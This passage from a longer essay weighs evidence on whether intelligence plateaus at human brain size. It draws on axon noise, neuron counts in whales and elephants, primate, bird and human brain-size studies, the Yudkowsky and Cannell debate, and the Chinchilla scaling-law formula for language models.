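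Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but noise limits how small they can be. An axon produces its signals with ion channels, tiny valves that sometimes open by accident because of heat. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon, which has many channels, but it can set off a false signal in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge whose group did these calculations, concludes that axons in the cortex's grey matter are close to the physical limit.

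Laughlin still doubts that brains have a hard limit, but expects each addition to be less worthwhile than the last. Thicker axons and more reliable ion channels both use more energy, which accounts for some of that decline, so the wiring and metabolic explanations partly overlap.

Primates also show that the point where wiring becomes a serious problem can shift. Their neurons are only slightly larger in species with bigger brains. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons. In rodents, doubling the brain's mass increases the number of neurons by only 60 percent. At that rate, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, so a biologist who had studied only rodents might have concluded that no animal could have that many.

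There may be less room for another improvement of that kind. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth notes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. When distant lineages arrive at the same design, it is often because the design is hard to improve. This is reasonable evidence that brains built from neurons are near some limit, but weak evidence about networks built from anything else.

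### Which wiring problems recur in chips

A machine has no ion channels, and its signals travel far faster than a brain's. At 10 metres a second, a plausible speed for a nerve fibre, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could have signal delays no longer than a human brain's.

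Moving information around is a problem for machines too, and that comparison somewhat understates it, because chips also work much faster than neurons. In a billionth of a second, long enough for a chip to complete at least one basic step, light in a fibre travels only 20 centimetres, so distance matters to an engineer who wants thousands of chips to work at full speed. A larger model also needs more chips, which have to exchange more numbers. In any network, connecting every unit to every other takes about four times as many connections each time the number of units doubles.

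Longer wiring has a different effect in artificial networks, however. A brain controls a body in a moving world, so a signal that arrives late may be useless. In an artificial network, the program normally waits for the numbers it needs before carrying out the next step. A longer wire delays the answer and makes the machine more expensive to run, but doesn't change the answer. Slow communication can therefore make a very large model impractical without making its extra parameters any less useful.

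Noise also becomes a problem when transistors, the switches in a chip, get too small. In 2011, the smallest measured about 22 nanometres. Scientific American warned that at about 10 nanometres, the presence or absence of a single boron atom would make a transistor behave unpredictably. Engineers have since changed the shape of transistors and fitted far more of them on each chip, although the parts have shrunk much less than product names such as "3 nanometres" suggest. Digital circuits also restore each signal to a clear 0 or 1, which stops small errors from building up. If transistors reach a minimum size, developers can still enlarge a network by adding more chips, but this requires more electricity and more communication between chips.

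## Why whales and elephants did not evolve larger brains still

Jacob Cannell argues that useful brain size has a limit, starting from the fact that much larger animals did not evolve much larger brains. They should have been able to if the human brain stopped growing only because it needed too much food. He writes that brains levelled off at around 200 billion neurons in three separate lineages: elephants, whales and hominids (humans and their extinct relatives). A blue whale weighs about 100 tonnes and is already the size of a hippopotamus at birth, so neither food nor childbirth should have kept its brain small. Cannell thinks it could carry trillions of neurons with almost no extra burden, but its brain makes up only 0.007 percent of its body, and he puts its neurons at roughly 100 billion.

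Cannell infers that even larger brains would bring no advantage. He doesn't claim to know why, but offers two quick theories. Signals may take too long to cross a larger brain, or a single body's senses and muscles may carry too little information for a larger mind to be useful. Whales and elephants are the strongest objection to the metabolic-cost account, because they seem to have energy to spare for larger brains but did not evolve them.

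### Is there a shared limit near 200 billion?

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza et al., 2014) reports that the brain of one adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. But 251 billion of these were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while this elephant had 45. The paper suggests that the extra cerebellar neurons may help control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

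In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used the same method on half of one whale's brain and doubled the result. They found 57 billion neurons, only 3.2 billion of them in the cortex, although the cortex weighed about twice as much as a human's. They predict that a blue whale has about 5 billion cortical neurons, based on how the number increases with brain mass in whales and their hoofed relatives. Its whole brain would have about 90 billion neurons if its ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons matched the minke's, or about 235 billion if it matched the elephant's.

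The whole-brain neuron counts are 57 billion for the minke whale, 86 billion for humans and 257 billion for the elephant, which do not fit Cannell's claim of a shared limit near 200 billion. They are consistent with a looser version of the claim, since they are within a factor of five of each other even though a minke whale weighs about 100 times as much as a person.

Even in the looser version, most of the neurons counted are cerebellar. In the cortex, which does more of the planning and reasoning, humans have three times as many neurons as the elephant and five times as many as the minke. If elephants and whales stopped where more cortical neurons became useless, our ancestors should have gained nothing by evolving so many more. However, cortical neuron counts are an imperfect guide to ability. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* points out that the evidence linking neuron counts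 to cognitive performance is ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group.

A fin whale may have about five times as many synapses as a human. Its brain weighs 7.1 kilograms, and according to *In the Light of Evolution*, the few available measurements suggest that synapse density in brain tissue is about the same across species. Model parameters are usually compared with synapses, and by that measure whales passed human-brain size long ago. The density may be lower in whales, though, because minke whale neurons have fewer of the tiny spines that receive signals than giraffe neurons do.

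### The disputed whale cortex

Other researchers have reported far more cortical neurons in whales, using stereology, which involves counting cells under a microscope in small tissue samples and scaling the count up to the whole cortex. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of 37.2 billion neurons in ten long-finned pilot whales, almost twice its comparison figure for humans. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal. Its measurements of the killer whale's neuron density and grey matter volume imply about 43 billion.

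| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons, from suspended nuclei | Cortical neurons, from tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion | about 20 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion | no total |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Pilot whale | 3.6 kg | about 3 billion (predicted) | 37.2 billion |
| Killer whale | 6.2 kg | about 5 billion (predicted) | about 43 billion |

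The two methods' estimates are fairly close for humans but differ by a factor of four for the minke whale and about ten for the dolphin family, which includes pilot whales and killer whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the gaps to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

Sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation. With random sampling, a count of 200 neurons has an error of only about 7 percent, and uneven tissue would make some totals too low and others too high. The estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Either a consistent bias is raising the estimates, or toothed whales really do have more densely packed neurons than the rule predicts.

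Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also found a mistake in Ridgway's figures. Ridgway gave the outer layer of the cortex, which is thick and has almost no neurons, the same weight as each of the other layers. Correcting this doesn't close the gap, because the killer whale would still have about 35 billion neurons even if that layer made up a third of the cortex.

The low minke count may be flawed too, because the newer method identifies neurons with a stain that could have missed some. Any missed neurons would have been counted among the 133 billion other cortical cells. If there were 9.6 billion of them, they would make up only about 7 percent of that total, which would be hard to notice. Defenders of the low count argue that the newer method can't have lost many cells, since both methods found similar numbers of glial cells, the brain's supporting cells. But similar glial counts don't rule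 out this error, because the missed neurons would have been misclassified rather than lost.

The low figure is still better supported for the minke, because the researchers processed the entire half-brain and the result fits a pattern from dozens of species. The question remains open for dolphins until someone uses the same method on them. Neither count supports a shared limit on the number of cortical neurons, because whales have far fewer than humans if the low counts are right, and some have at least twice as many if the high counts are right.

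### What a trillion neurons would cost

Even a small share of a whale's energy is a lot of food. At the rodent and primate rate of 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, a trillion neurons would need 6,000 kilocalories a day, roughly what two or three people eat. The table compares this with the energy each animal uses at rest, estimated with Kleiber's law.

| Animal | Body mass | Resting energy per day | Share needed for a trillion neurons |
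|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 kg | 1,700 kcal | 350 percent |
| African elephant | 5 tonnes | 42,000 kcal | 14 percent |
| Minke whale | 6.8 tonnes | 52,000 kcal | 12 percent |
| Blue whale | 100 tonnes | 390,000 kcal | 1.5 percent |

For an elephant or a minke whale, a trillion neurons would be a serious metabolic burden, about half the burden that the human brain places on us. Cannell's claim that they would use a negligible share of the animal's energy holds only for the very largest whales. Even in those whales, selection would act against a steady energy loss of 1.5 percent unless the extra neurons helped the animal gain at least that much.

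Genetic evidence hints that fuelling the brain mattered in elephant evolution. According to *Aging*, an article on what elephants can teach about growing old, genes for the proteins that help cells use oxygen to get energy have changed unusually fast in both elephants and humans. Long life could also explain this, since both live for decades.

Diving animals also have to supply their brains with oxygen while they hold their breath. Ridgway and colleagues compared a killer whale with a Cuvier's beaked whale of similar body size. The killer whale's brain was three times as heavy. Killer whales dive for little more than ten minutes, while beaked whales can stay down for over two hours. Similarly, a bottlenose dolphin had a larger brain than a pygmy sperm whale, and its species makes shorter dives. With so few animals, other differences could explain the pattern, such as how much oxygen the muscles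 store. The giant sperm whale has one of the largest brains of any animal, at around 8 to 10 kilograms, but dives for an hour or more. Its body is so big that its brain uses only a small share of the oxygen, and the same would be true of a blue whale.

### What a cleverer whale would gain

In Patel's interview, Shulman argued that extra intelligence is worth less to an animal that can do little with it. Whales have large brains partly because their bodies are large, but they have no hands, so they can't make much use of a clever idea about tools. Evolution also favors a slightly larger brain only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks within the next few generations, even if it might have led to language and technology a million years later.

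This argument works well for a blue whale, which filters small animals out of seawater and would probably get little extra food from better planning. Dolphins chase individual prey, and Ridgway and colleagues suggest that dolphins' extra neurons may help them catch prey that is more elusive but richer in energy. A killer whale has a much smaller body than a blue whale but a brain nearly as heavy, as one would expect if intelligence is more useful to a hunter.

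The lack of hands doesn't explain why elephants didn't evolve larger brains, since their trunks are good at handling things and they do use tools. Whales and dolphins have some culture. Some whales learn complex songs from each other, and some dolphins pass on the use of tools. But they seem to lack culture that keeps accumulating, giving each generation more to learn than the last. Shulman thinks this kind of culture made larger brains so valuable to our ancestors, and elephants lack it too.

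Whale brains may have grown large to stay warm rather than to improve thinking. Paul Manger, one of the researchers on the minke study, has proposed that they grew as the oceans cooled, because a large brain with many heat-producing cells keeps working in cold water. In the minke whale, all the cortical neurons contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with about 35 percent in its hoofed relatives. Other biologists reject the proposal and think whales' complex social lives favoured larger brains. If Manger is right, whale brains stopped growing when they were warm enough, and their size is not evidence of how much whales benefited from thinking.

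### Larger, sparser neurons

In whales and elephants, as in rodents, each added kilogram of brain contains fewer neurons than the last. The average neuron in the elephant's cortex takes up 10 to 40 times as much space as in other mammals. This counts against Cannell's argument, which also depends on big animals being able to turn extra brain tissue into extra neurons easily.

A whale would need a brain of about 46 kilograms to have as many cortical neurons as a person, according to the rule that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for whales. A brain with a trillion neurons would weigh about 107 kilograms if the minke's brain were scaled up along the trend for non-primate mammals. That brain would use about a tenth of a blue whale's resting energy if it used as much per kilogram as a human brain, far more than the 1.5 percent in the table. These are long extrapolations, and tissue with sparser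 neurons probably uses less energy per kilogram. If the high neuron counts for dolphins are correct, the rule for cortical neurons is also wrong for at least some whales.

Signal delay is a more plausible limit at these sizes. A 107-kilogram brain of the same shape as ours would be about four times as wide, so signals travelling at the same speed would take four times as long to cross it. That could make added neurons less useful to a whale, but the limit would come from slow nerve fibres. Cannell's other suggestion is that a brain acts through the narrow channel of one body. More thought may therefore bring a whale nothing, whereas a generative model can serve many users at once.

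### What three lineages can show

Three lineages are a small sample, and Cannell chose them because they have very large brains. The largest brains in several groups can easily fall within a factor of five of each other without a common limit. All three lineages are also mammals with the same basic kind of neuron, so we can't tell from them whether a limit applies to anything else. Elephants may also still be evolving larger brains. Brain size relative to body size rose about tenfold over the history of their order, and we can't tell from modern elephants whether that growth has ended.

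Given Cannell's argument, the metabolic-cost account can explain the brain size of the largest whales only if the benefit of a larger brain is low. We can't infer this from humans, because a larger brain would take so much of a person's energy that selection could reject it even if it brought large benefits. It would take a smaller share of a blue whale's energy, so the benefit must be smaller too, assuming that selection has had time and suitable mutations to work with.

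Extra neurons could bring a whale little benefit either because they add little ability or because the added ability does little to increase its number of offspring. Suppose that a trillion extra neurons would lower a whale's fitness by 1.5 percent, before counting any benefit. If they added ten units of ability, each raising fitness by 0.1 percent, the gain would be 1 percent, and the brain would not grow. The gain would be the same if they added one unit that raised fitness by 1 percent. The size of a whale's brain therefore fits both Cannell's view that the neurons add little ability and Shulman's view that whales benefit little from the ability they add.

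To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure ability directly in related animals with different numbers of neurons. The dolphin family would be a good place to start. Ridgway's measurements imply about 6 billion cortical neurons for a common dolphin, 10 billion for a bottlenose dolphin and 43 billion for a killer whale. If bottlenose dolphins learned and solved new problems better than common dolphins, but killer whales did no better than bottlenose dolphins on tests that suited all three, that would favour Cannell's reading, especially if ability also levelled off at a similar number of neurons in other families. If killer whales did clearly better, their extra neurons would still be adding ability at more than twice the human count or, if the low counts are right, at a count where our own lineage also kept gaining ability.

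## Whether larger brains think better

No one has given dolphins those tests, so evidence on whether larger brains think better must come from other animals and from differences between people. The case for further gains from size depends on this evidence, because the metabolic-cost account only removes a reason to expect a ceiling.

### Brain size and test scores in primates

Biologists long explained human intelligence by the size of our brains relative to our bodies. On this view, an animal needs a certain amount of brain to run its body, and only the surplus makes it clever. The human brain is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our weight, and three times as large as expected for a primate of that weight. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* gives capuchin monkeys as a counterexample. They have much larger brains for their size than gorillas do,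 but they do worse on cognitive tests.

According to Discover's *what are the smartest primates*, the psychologist Robert Deaner ranked 24 primate genera, or groups of closely related species, on nine types of task, such as finding a way through a maze. Few genera did well on one task and very badly on another, so he could give each an overall score. The great apes came near the top and lemurs near the bottom. In 2007 Deaner and his colleagues compared eight measures of brain size to see which best predicted these scores. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted the scores well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not.

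A 2014 study led by MacLean tested self-control in 36 species, including some birds, and absolute brain size again predicted the results best. A later review, *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, says that research on primates consistently finds the same, but that the neocortex's size relative to the rest of the brain also predicts ability.

These comparisons support the idea that larger brains think better, but they have several weaknesses. Spider monkeys rank above gorillas on Deaner's list, although their brains are much smaller. Larger primates live longer, which gives them more time to learn, so experience may explain part of the apparent effect of brain size. Related species also share many traits besides brain size, so the 24 genera provide far fewer than 24 independent tests.

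The tests may also favour some animals. In one of MacLean's tasks, an animal sees food inside a transparent cylinder and has to reach in through the open end rather than bump into the front. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, gave this task to domestic cats, whose brains are less than a tenth the size of a chimpanzee's. The cats did as well as great apes when the cylinder was large, but noticeably worse when it was small. If cylinder size can affect scores that much, a ranking based on this task partly measures how well the equipment suits each species.

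Deaner thinks some correction for body size is probably necessary, because a larger body sends more signals for the brain to handle. *A farewell to EQ* estimates the correction from primate species in which one sex is much larger than the other, assuming that males and females are about equally clever. By this estimate, the brain size needed for a given level of ability is proportional to body mass to the power of about 0.27, so an animal with twice the body mass would need a brain about 20 percent larger to be equally clever.

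This rule gives an odd result outside primates. To be as intelligent as a person, a five-tonne elephant would need a 4.8-kilogram brain, about 3.2 times as heavy as ours. An African elephant's brain weighs 4.6 kilograms, so either elephants are almost as intelligent as people, or brain mass is the wrong measure for comparing distantly related animals.

### Neurons instead of grams

Herculano-Houzel argues for the second explanation. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, and a rhesus monkey and a capybara both have brains of 70 to 80 grams, but the animals in each pair behave very differently. A possible reason is that, by her counts, a large primate brain has far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size.

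She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about the number of neurons and the energy use expected of a primate brain its size. She thinks it is remarkable only for how many neurons it has. If so, human abilities are the best example of what added neurons can do. But her evidence comes from counting cells, and two brains that follow the same rule for cell numbers could still have quite different circuits.

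Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that when one primate's cortex has ten times as many neurons as another's, it has only about seven times as many neurons with long-distance connections through the white matter. Larger primate brains therefore rely more on local connections, and a human brain twice the size of ours would probably rely on them more than ours does.

A brain-scanning study led by Valentin Riedl at the Technical University of Munich measured energy use and signalling in the brains of 30 people. According to The Conversation, the areas that expanded most during human evolution used about 67 percent more energy per gram than the networks for sensing and movement. The extra energy seems to go to signalling by chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which adjust how readily neurons communicate. The article concludes that human thinking depends on better connectivity as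 well as on a bigger brain.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study compared parts of the human brain only with each other. Without similar scans of apes, we can't tell whether the extra energy use is new in humans or shared by all primates. If it is new, some of our advantage over chimpanzees came from the way our neurons communicate, and counting neurons would overstate how much a larger brain helps.

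### Birds with small, dense brains

Crows and parrots show even more clearly that ability doesn't depend on brain mass alone. MacLean's study included few birds, so Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) tested three members of the crow family. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that they performed about as well as great apes. The cat results are a reason to be careful with this task, but *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for a wider set of abilities.

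Neuron counts explain part of this. According to *Bird brains*, a commentary on the crow results, Olkowicz and colleagues found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass. More of these neurons are in the forebrain, and they are small and close together, which may speed up communication between them. Flight probably favoured this design, because a heavy head makes flying harder.

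*Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* adds that some crows and parrots have as many neurons as some monkeys in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. A raven has far fewer of these neurons than a chimpanzee, however. If ravens do think as well as great apes, they do so with smaller brains and fewer pallial neurons, so their circuits must be more efficient at the tasks tested.

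The number of neurons still seems to matter among birds. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a survey in which birds with larger brains and more pallial neurons were more innovative. Bird and primate brains therefore both appear to do better with more neurons, even though their designs are very different and one of them gets more from each neuron. This makes it more likely that size benefits brains in general, not just those of primates, although innovation in wild birds is a loose measure of intelligence.

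### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparisons between people are more relevant to the plateau argument because they cover brain sizes near the supposed ceiling. Researchers measure brain volume with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and compare it with intelligence test scores.

*Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* describes two reviews that combined many such studies, an early one by McDaniel and a larger one by Pietschnig and colleagues. Pietschnig's group concluded that the published literature exaggerates the correlation, partly because striking results are easier to publish, but still found a real one after allowing for this. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes a re-analysis of the same data that found a higher correlation among healthy adults, and a still higher one in studies with better intelligence tests.

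Nave and colleagues avoided the publication problem in 2019 by registering their analysis in advance. They used volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and adjusted for height and social background, both of which could make brain size and test scores rise together. Their result may be too low, because their test was short and, according to *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, the project's original tests were not very reliable. A later analysis with a fuller set of tests found a stronger link between brain size and test scores.

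Lee and colleagues, also in 2019, compared siblings, who share their parents, their home and much of their childhood diet. If those shared conditions explained the whole correlation, the sibling with the larger brain would have no advantage.

| Study | People | Correlation | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel | over 1,500 | 0.33 | little beyond combining 37 studies |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | over 8,000 | 0.24 | publication bias |
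| Re-analysis of Pietschnig's data | healthy adults only | 0.31 | illness |
| Same, with better tests | fewer | 0.39 | illness and poor tests |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | age, sex, height, social background and ancestry |
| UK Biobank, fuller tests | 18,426 | 0.28 | age and sex |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,022 | 0.18 | whatever siblings share, and imperfect tests |

Lee's group found almost the same result, 0.19, in a second set of 2,698 people, using head circumference instead of a scan. The sibling comparison answers much of Yudkowsky's concern about childhood nutrition and parasites. An illness in infancy could still affect one sibling and not the other, but the comparison makes it likely that a larger brain improves test scores somewhat.

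The effect is small. If a standard deviation of brain size is about 10 percent, the correlations in the table imply that a person whose brain is 10 percent larger than average scores about three to six IQ points higher. Other things clearly matter too. The correlation is about equally strong within each sex, and men's brains are larger than women's on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. The usual explanation is that other features of brain structure and connectivity make up for the difference in size.

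These correlations alone can't show whether ability plateaus at the average human brain size. If ability rose with brain size up to that average and then stayed flat, researchers would still find a positive correlation, because people with smaller brains would score lower. The correlation would be about half as strong as if the rise continued, so a correlation of 0.2 could come from a moderate effect across the whole range or a stronger effect that stops at the average. To tell which, researchers would have to look separately at people with large brains. A sample the size of Nave's should include more than 2,000 people with brains at least 10 percent larger than average, which is enough for a fair test.

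It would be a strange coincidence if ability stopped rising exactly at the average brain size, so the simplest reading is that it still rises slowly with size in living people. But the evidence covers only human brains, the largest of which are perhaps a third larger than average, so we can't use it to predict how well a brain ten times the size would think.

### Size or algorithms

Humans and chimpanzees differ far more in ability than people with large and small brains do. To judge what more size could bring, it is therefore important to know how much of the gap between the two species comes from brain size.

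Yudkowsky thinks that enlarging a brain does not improve its thinking much. He argues that if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, humans should have evolved much sooner, because organ size can change quickly under strong selection. It took millions of years, so most of that time probably went into improving the brain's algorithms. He also points to von Neumann, who was far more productive than an average scientist, though his brain was less than twice the average size.

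Shulman and Cannell give more of the credit to size and learning time. Cannell argues that evolution took a standard primate brain, enlarged it, lengthened childhood and added language. He compares this to the GPT series, in which OpenAI made each model bigger but kept much the same design. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts fit this view well.

The genetic evidence is also consistent with this view, but doesn't settle the matter. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* notes that human mental abilities expanded enormously in under two million years, apparently with only a few genetic differences from other primates. A few mutations could easily enlarge an organ or slow its development, while a whole set of new algorithms would seem to require many. But the paper proposes that a few genetic changes reorganised the brain's network of connections.

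Yudkowsky's argument from slowness also has a gap, because it assumes that selection for larger brains was strong throughout. If the metabolic-cost account is right, a larger brain often wasn't worth the extra food it needed until hunting, cooking or shared childcare made food easier to get. Brains could then have grown slowly because diets improved slowly, even if size accounted for most of the improvement in thinking.

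The two factors are also hard to separate, because each makes the other more valuable. Yudkowsky compares a better algorithm to an innovation that costs a million dollars and improves everything a company does by 1 percent, which is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million dollars and a great one for a company worth a billion. An animal with a spider-sized brain would gain so little from most improvements to its algorithms that they might never spread through the population. So a larger brain could have been necessary for the better algorithms to evolve at all, in which case the gap can't be neatly divided into a share due to size and a share due to algorithms.

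If Shulman and Cannell are right, the return on brain size was steep all the way from ape to human. A brain four times as large that learned for twice as long would have had about eight times as much total computation for learning. That is a modest step for language models, since GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest version of GPT-2. If an eightfold increase separates chimpanzees from people, it would be surprising if returns vanished at that point. This is a difficulty for Cannell, who also thinks that brains are close to a limit. He could reply that language explains much of the difference between chimpanzees and people, but that would mean brain size explains less of it.

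If Yudkowsky is right, the return on size alone was smaller. He treats the growth of the human brain only as evidence against the idea that each small gain in intelligence always needs a huge increase in hardware, because human intelligence took a brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times. On his view, developers could also get around a ceiling on size by improving a network's algorithms without making it larger.

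### Gains that can happen only once

Cannell's appeal to language suggests a better argument for a plateau than the fact that brains stopped growing. Perhaps humans got so far ahead of other animals by acquiring language, a threshold that can be crossed only once. There are also far more people than chimpanzees, and people can pass on what they learn, including in writing. To the extent that these advantages explain why people landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, larger brains don't. A brain larger than ours, or a network larger than a brain, might then gain little from its extra size.

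Yudkowsky argues both sides of this at length. His first reply is that people needed both language and brains that could use it. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

He also doubts that humans have fully crossed the threshold. A person can explain how to play the violin but can't copy the skill into someone else's head, while an AI could copy itself thousands of times with all its skills intact. A defender of the one-time gain can answer that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little might matter much more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky's best response is that the printing press, invented thousands of years after writing, only made an existing kind of communication cheaper, but the gains that followed seem to have been larger than those from writing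 or speech.

Another possible threshold is generality, the ability to think about any subject. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), according to a "General Intelligence Theorem", a mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable. The characters' minds run on fast computers, but there are no superintelligences, because there is nothing further to understand.

The idea resembles a well-known result about computers, which is that a very simple imaginary computer called a universal Turing machine can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and endless paper could do the same by following the machine's rules, so in a sense a patient person could compute anything that any mind or machine can.

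Yudkowsky replies that being able to follow the steps is different from understanding. Someone who had failed to learn linear algebra could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, and the simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person doing the simulation still wouldn't. An immortal mouse would also be universal in this sense, so universality can't be what separates people from mice. The result also doesn't account for speed. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain, someone who did one operation per second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of thought.

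He thinks the idea of a generality threshold has one plausible defence. Perhaps there are only so many useful discoveries to make, and human-level thinking is enough to grasp them all. Every future technology people have imagined seems to be within human understanding. But people can only list technologies they can imagine, so this would seem true even if there were others beyond human understanding.

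Yudkowsky's general answer is that every gain happens only once. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but that was no reason to expect invention to stop after it. He accepts that our ancestors crossed some important thresholds. But he finds it very hard to believe that a species as young as ours has crossed them all, especially since he can name some it hasn't, such as gaining the ability to rewrite its own algorithms.

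*Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives some support to that view. It proposes that animal minds went through five major transitions, each of which changed how the brain computes and made new kinds of learning possible. The paper describes this account as speculative, because brains don't fossilise. If it is roughly right, minds have crossed a threshold more than once. But these transitions changed how brains were organised, so the next one might require a new design and not just more neurons.

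### What a brain larger than ours might do

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram considers what more neurons would add if the brain's basic design stayed the same. He starts from the idea that, for many systems, even the most intelligent brain can find out what they will do only by working through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. But every such system also has some regularities that allow shortcuts. An astronomer, for example, can predict an eclipse without calculating the Moon's position at every moment until then. Brains survive by finding these regularities, and Wolfram expects a larger brain to find and use more of them.

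He predicts that a larger brain might be able to handle a language with millions of common words, compared with about 30,000 in a typical human language. One word could then express what takes us a phrase, though the language would take longer to learn and might be less flexible. He also thinks a larger brain could probably hold more than the roughly five to seven items that adults can keep in mind at once, which would let it follow more deeply nested sentences and longer chains of abstraction. It could also know enough about many distant fields to notice connections that no person could see.

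Wolfram thinks that a larger brain of the same design would still have a single stream of thought, and that following several at once would require a different design. He also thinks that some very abstract kinds of computation would remain beyond the larger brain. So he thinks minds like ours have limits, but he sees no reason for them to reach those limits at our size. He compares a person listening to a much larger brain to a dog listening to a conversation about philosophy.

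Wolfram's claims about larger brains are all informed speculation. Brain size and working memory are less closely linked than he suggests, and nobody can enlarge a human brain to check. His quadcopter example is easier to test. People can fly helicopters, but they couldn't fly quadcopters, which have four rotors, until electronics handled most of the control. Wolfram thinks a larger brain should be able to control more moving parts at once, and suggests testing this with artificial networks.

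## What scaling laws predict for models larger than a brain

Artificial networks already provide a limited version of the test Wolfram suggested. Nobody has fully trained a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses, but researchers have trained hundreds of smaller ones and fitted scaling laws that predict how well larger ones would perform. These predictions bear on premise 4 of the plateau argument, that artificial networks level off at the same size as brains.

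### Size and text

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. This means that each tenfold increase in model size, for example, cuts the loss by the same percentage. The paper studied trends over a range of more than ten million to one.

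Kaplan's group advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make the network larger. With ten times as much computation, they recommended a network 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded instead that size and text should grow equally, about threefold each for the same tenfold increase. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter training look less effective than it was.

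To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a network a quarter the size of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, on about four times as much text, using the same amount of computation. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher or a rival with 530 billion parameters. Chinchilla had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the rival on only 270 billion, so the comparison doesn't show that size had stopped helping.

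### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one equation:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The loss is in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

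The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the size penalty by 54 percent, and multiplying the amount of text by ten cuts the data penalty by 48 percent.

Brain size doesn't appear in the formula. Its only absolute limit is E, which depends on how predictable the text is. This is weaker evidence against the plateau argument than it may seem, because the researchers chose a smooth formula, which would not show a ceiling even if networks hit one at some size far beyond those in the experiments.

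### From one trillion to 100 trillion parameters

Suppose a developer trains a network with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. With the published constants, the size penalty is 0.034 and the data penalty is 0.084. Enlarging the network to 100 trillion parameters lowers the size penalty by 0.027, to 0.007, and leaves the data penalty unchanged. An infinitely large network would remove only the remaining 0.007 of the size penalty.

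If a developer kept enlarging the network without adding text, the loss would become almost flat near brain scale, around 100 trillion parameters. This would look just like the plateau that the argument predicts, but more text would lower the loss again. A stall at that size would therefore support the plateau argument only if the network also had enough data.

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from a figure, reading size and computation from each point's position and loss from its colour. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical run. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had also stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

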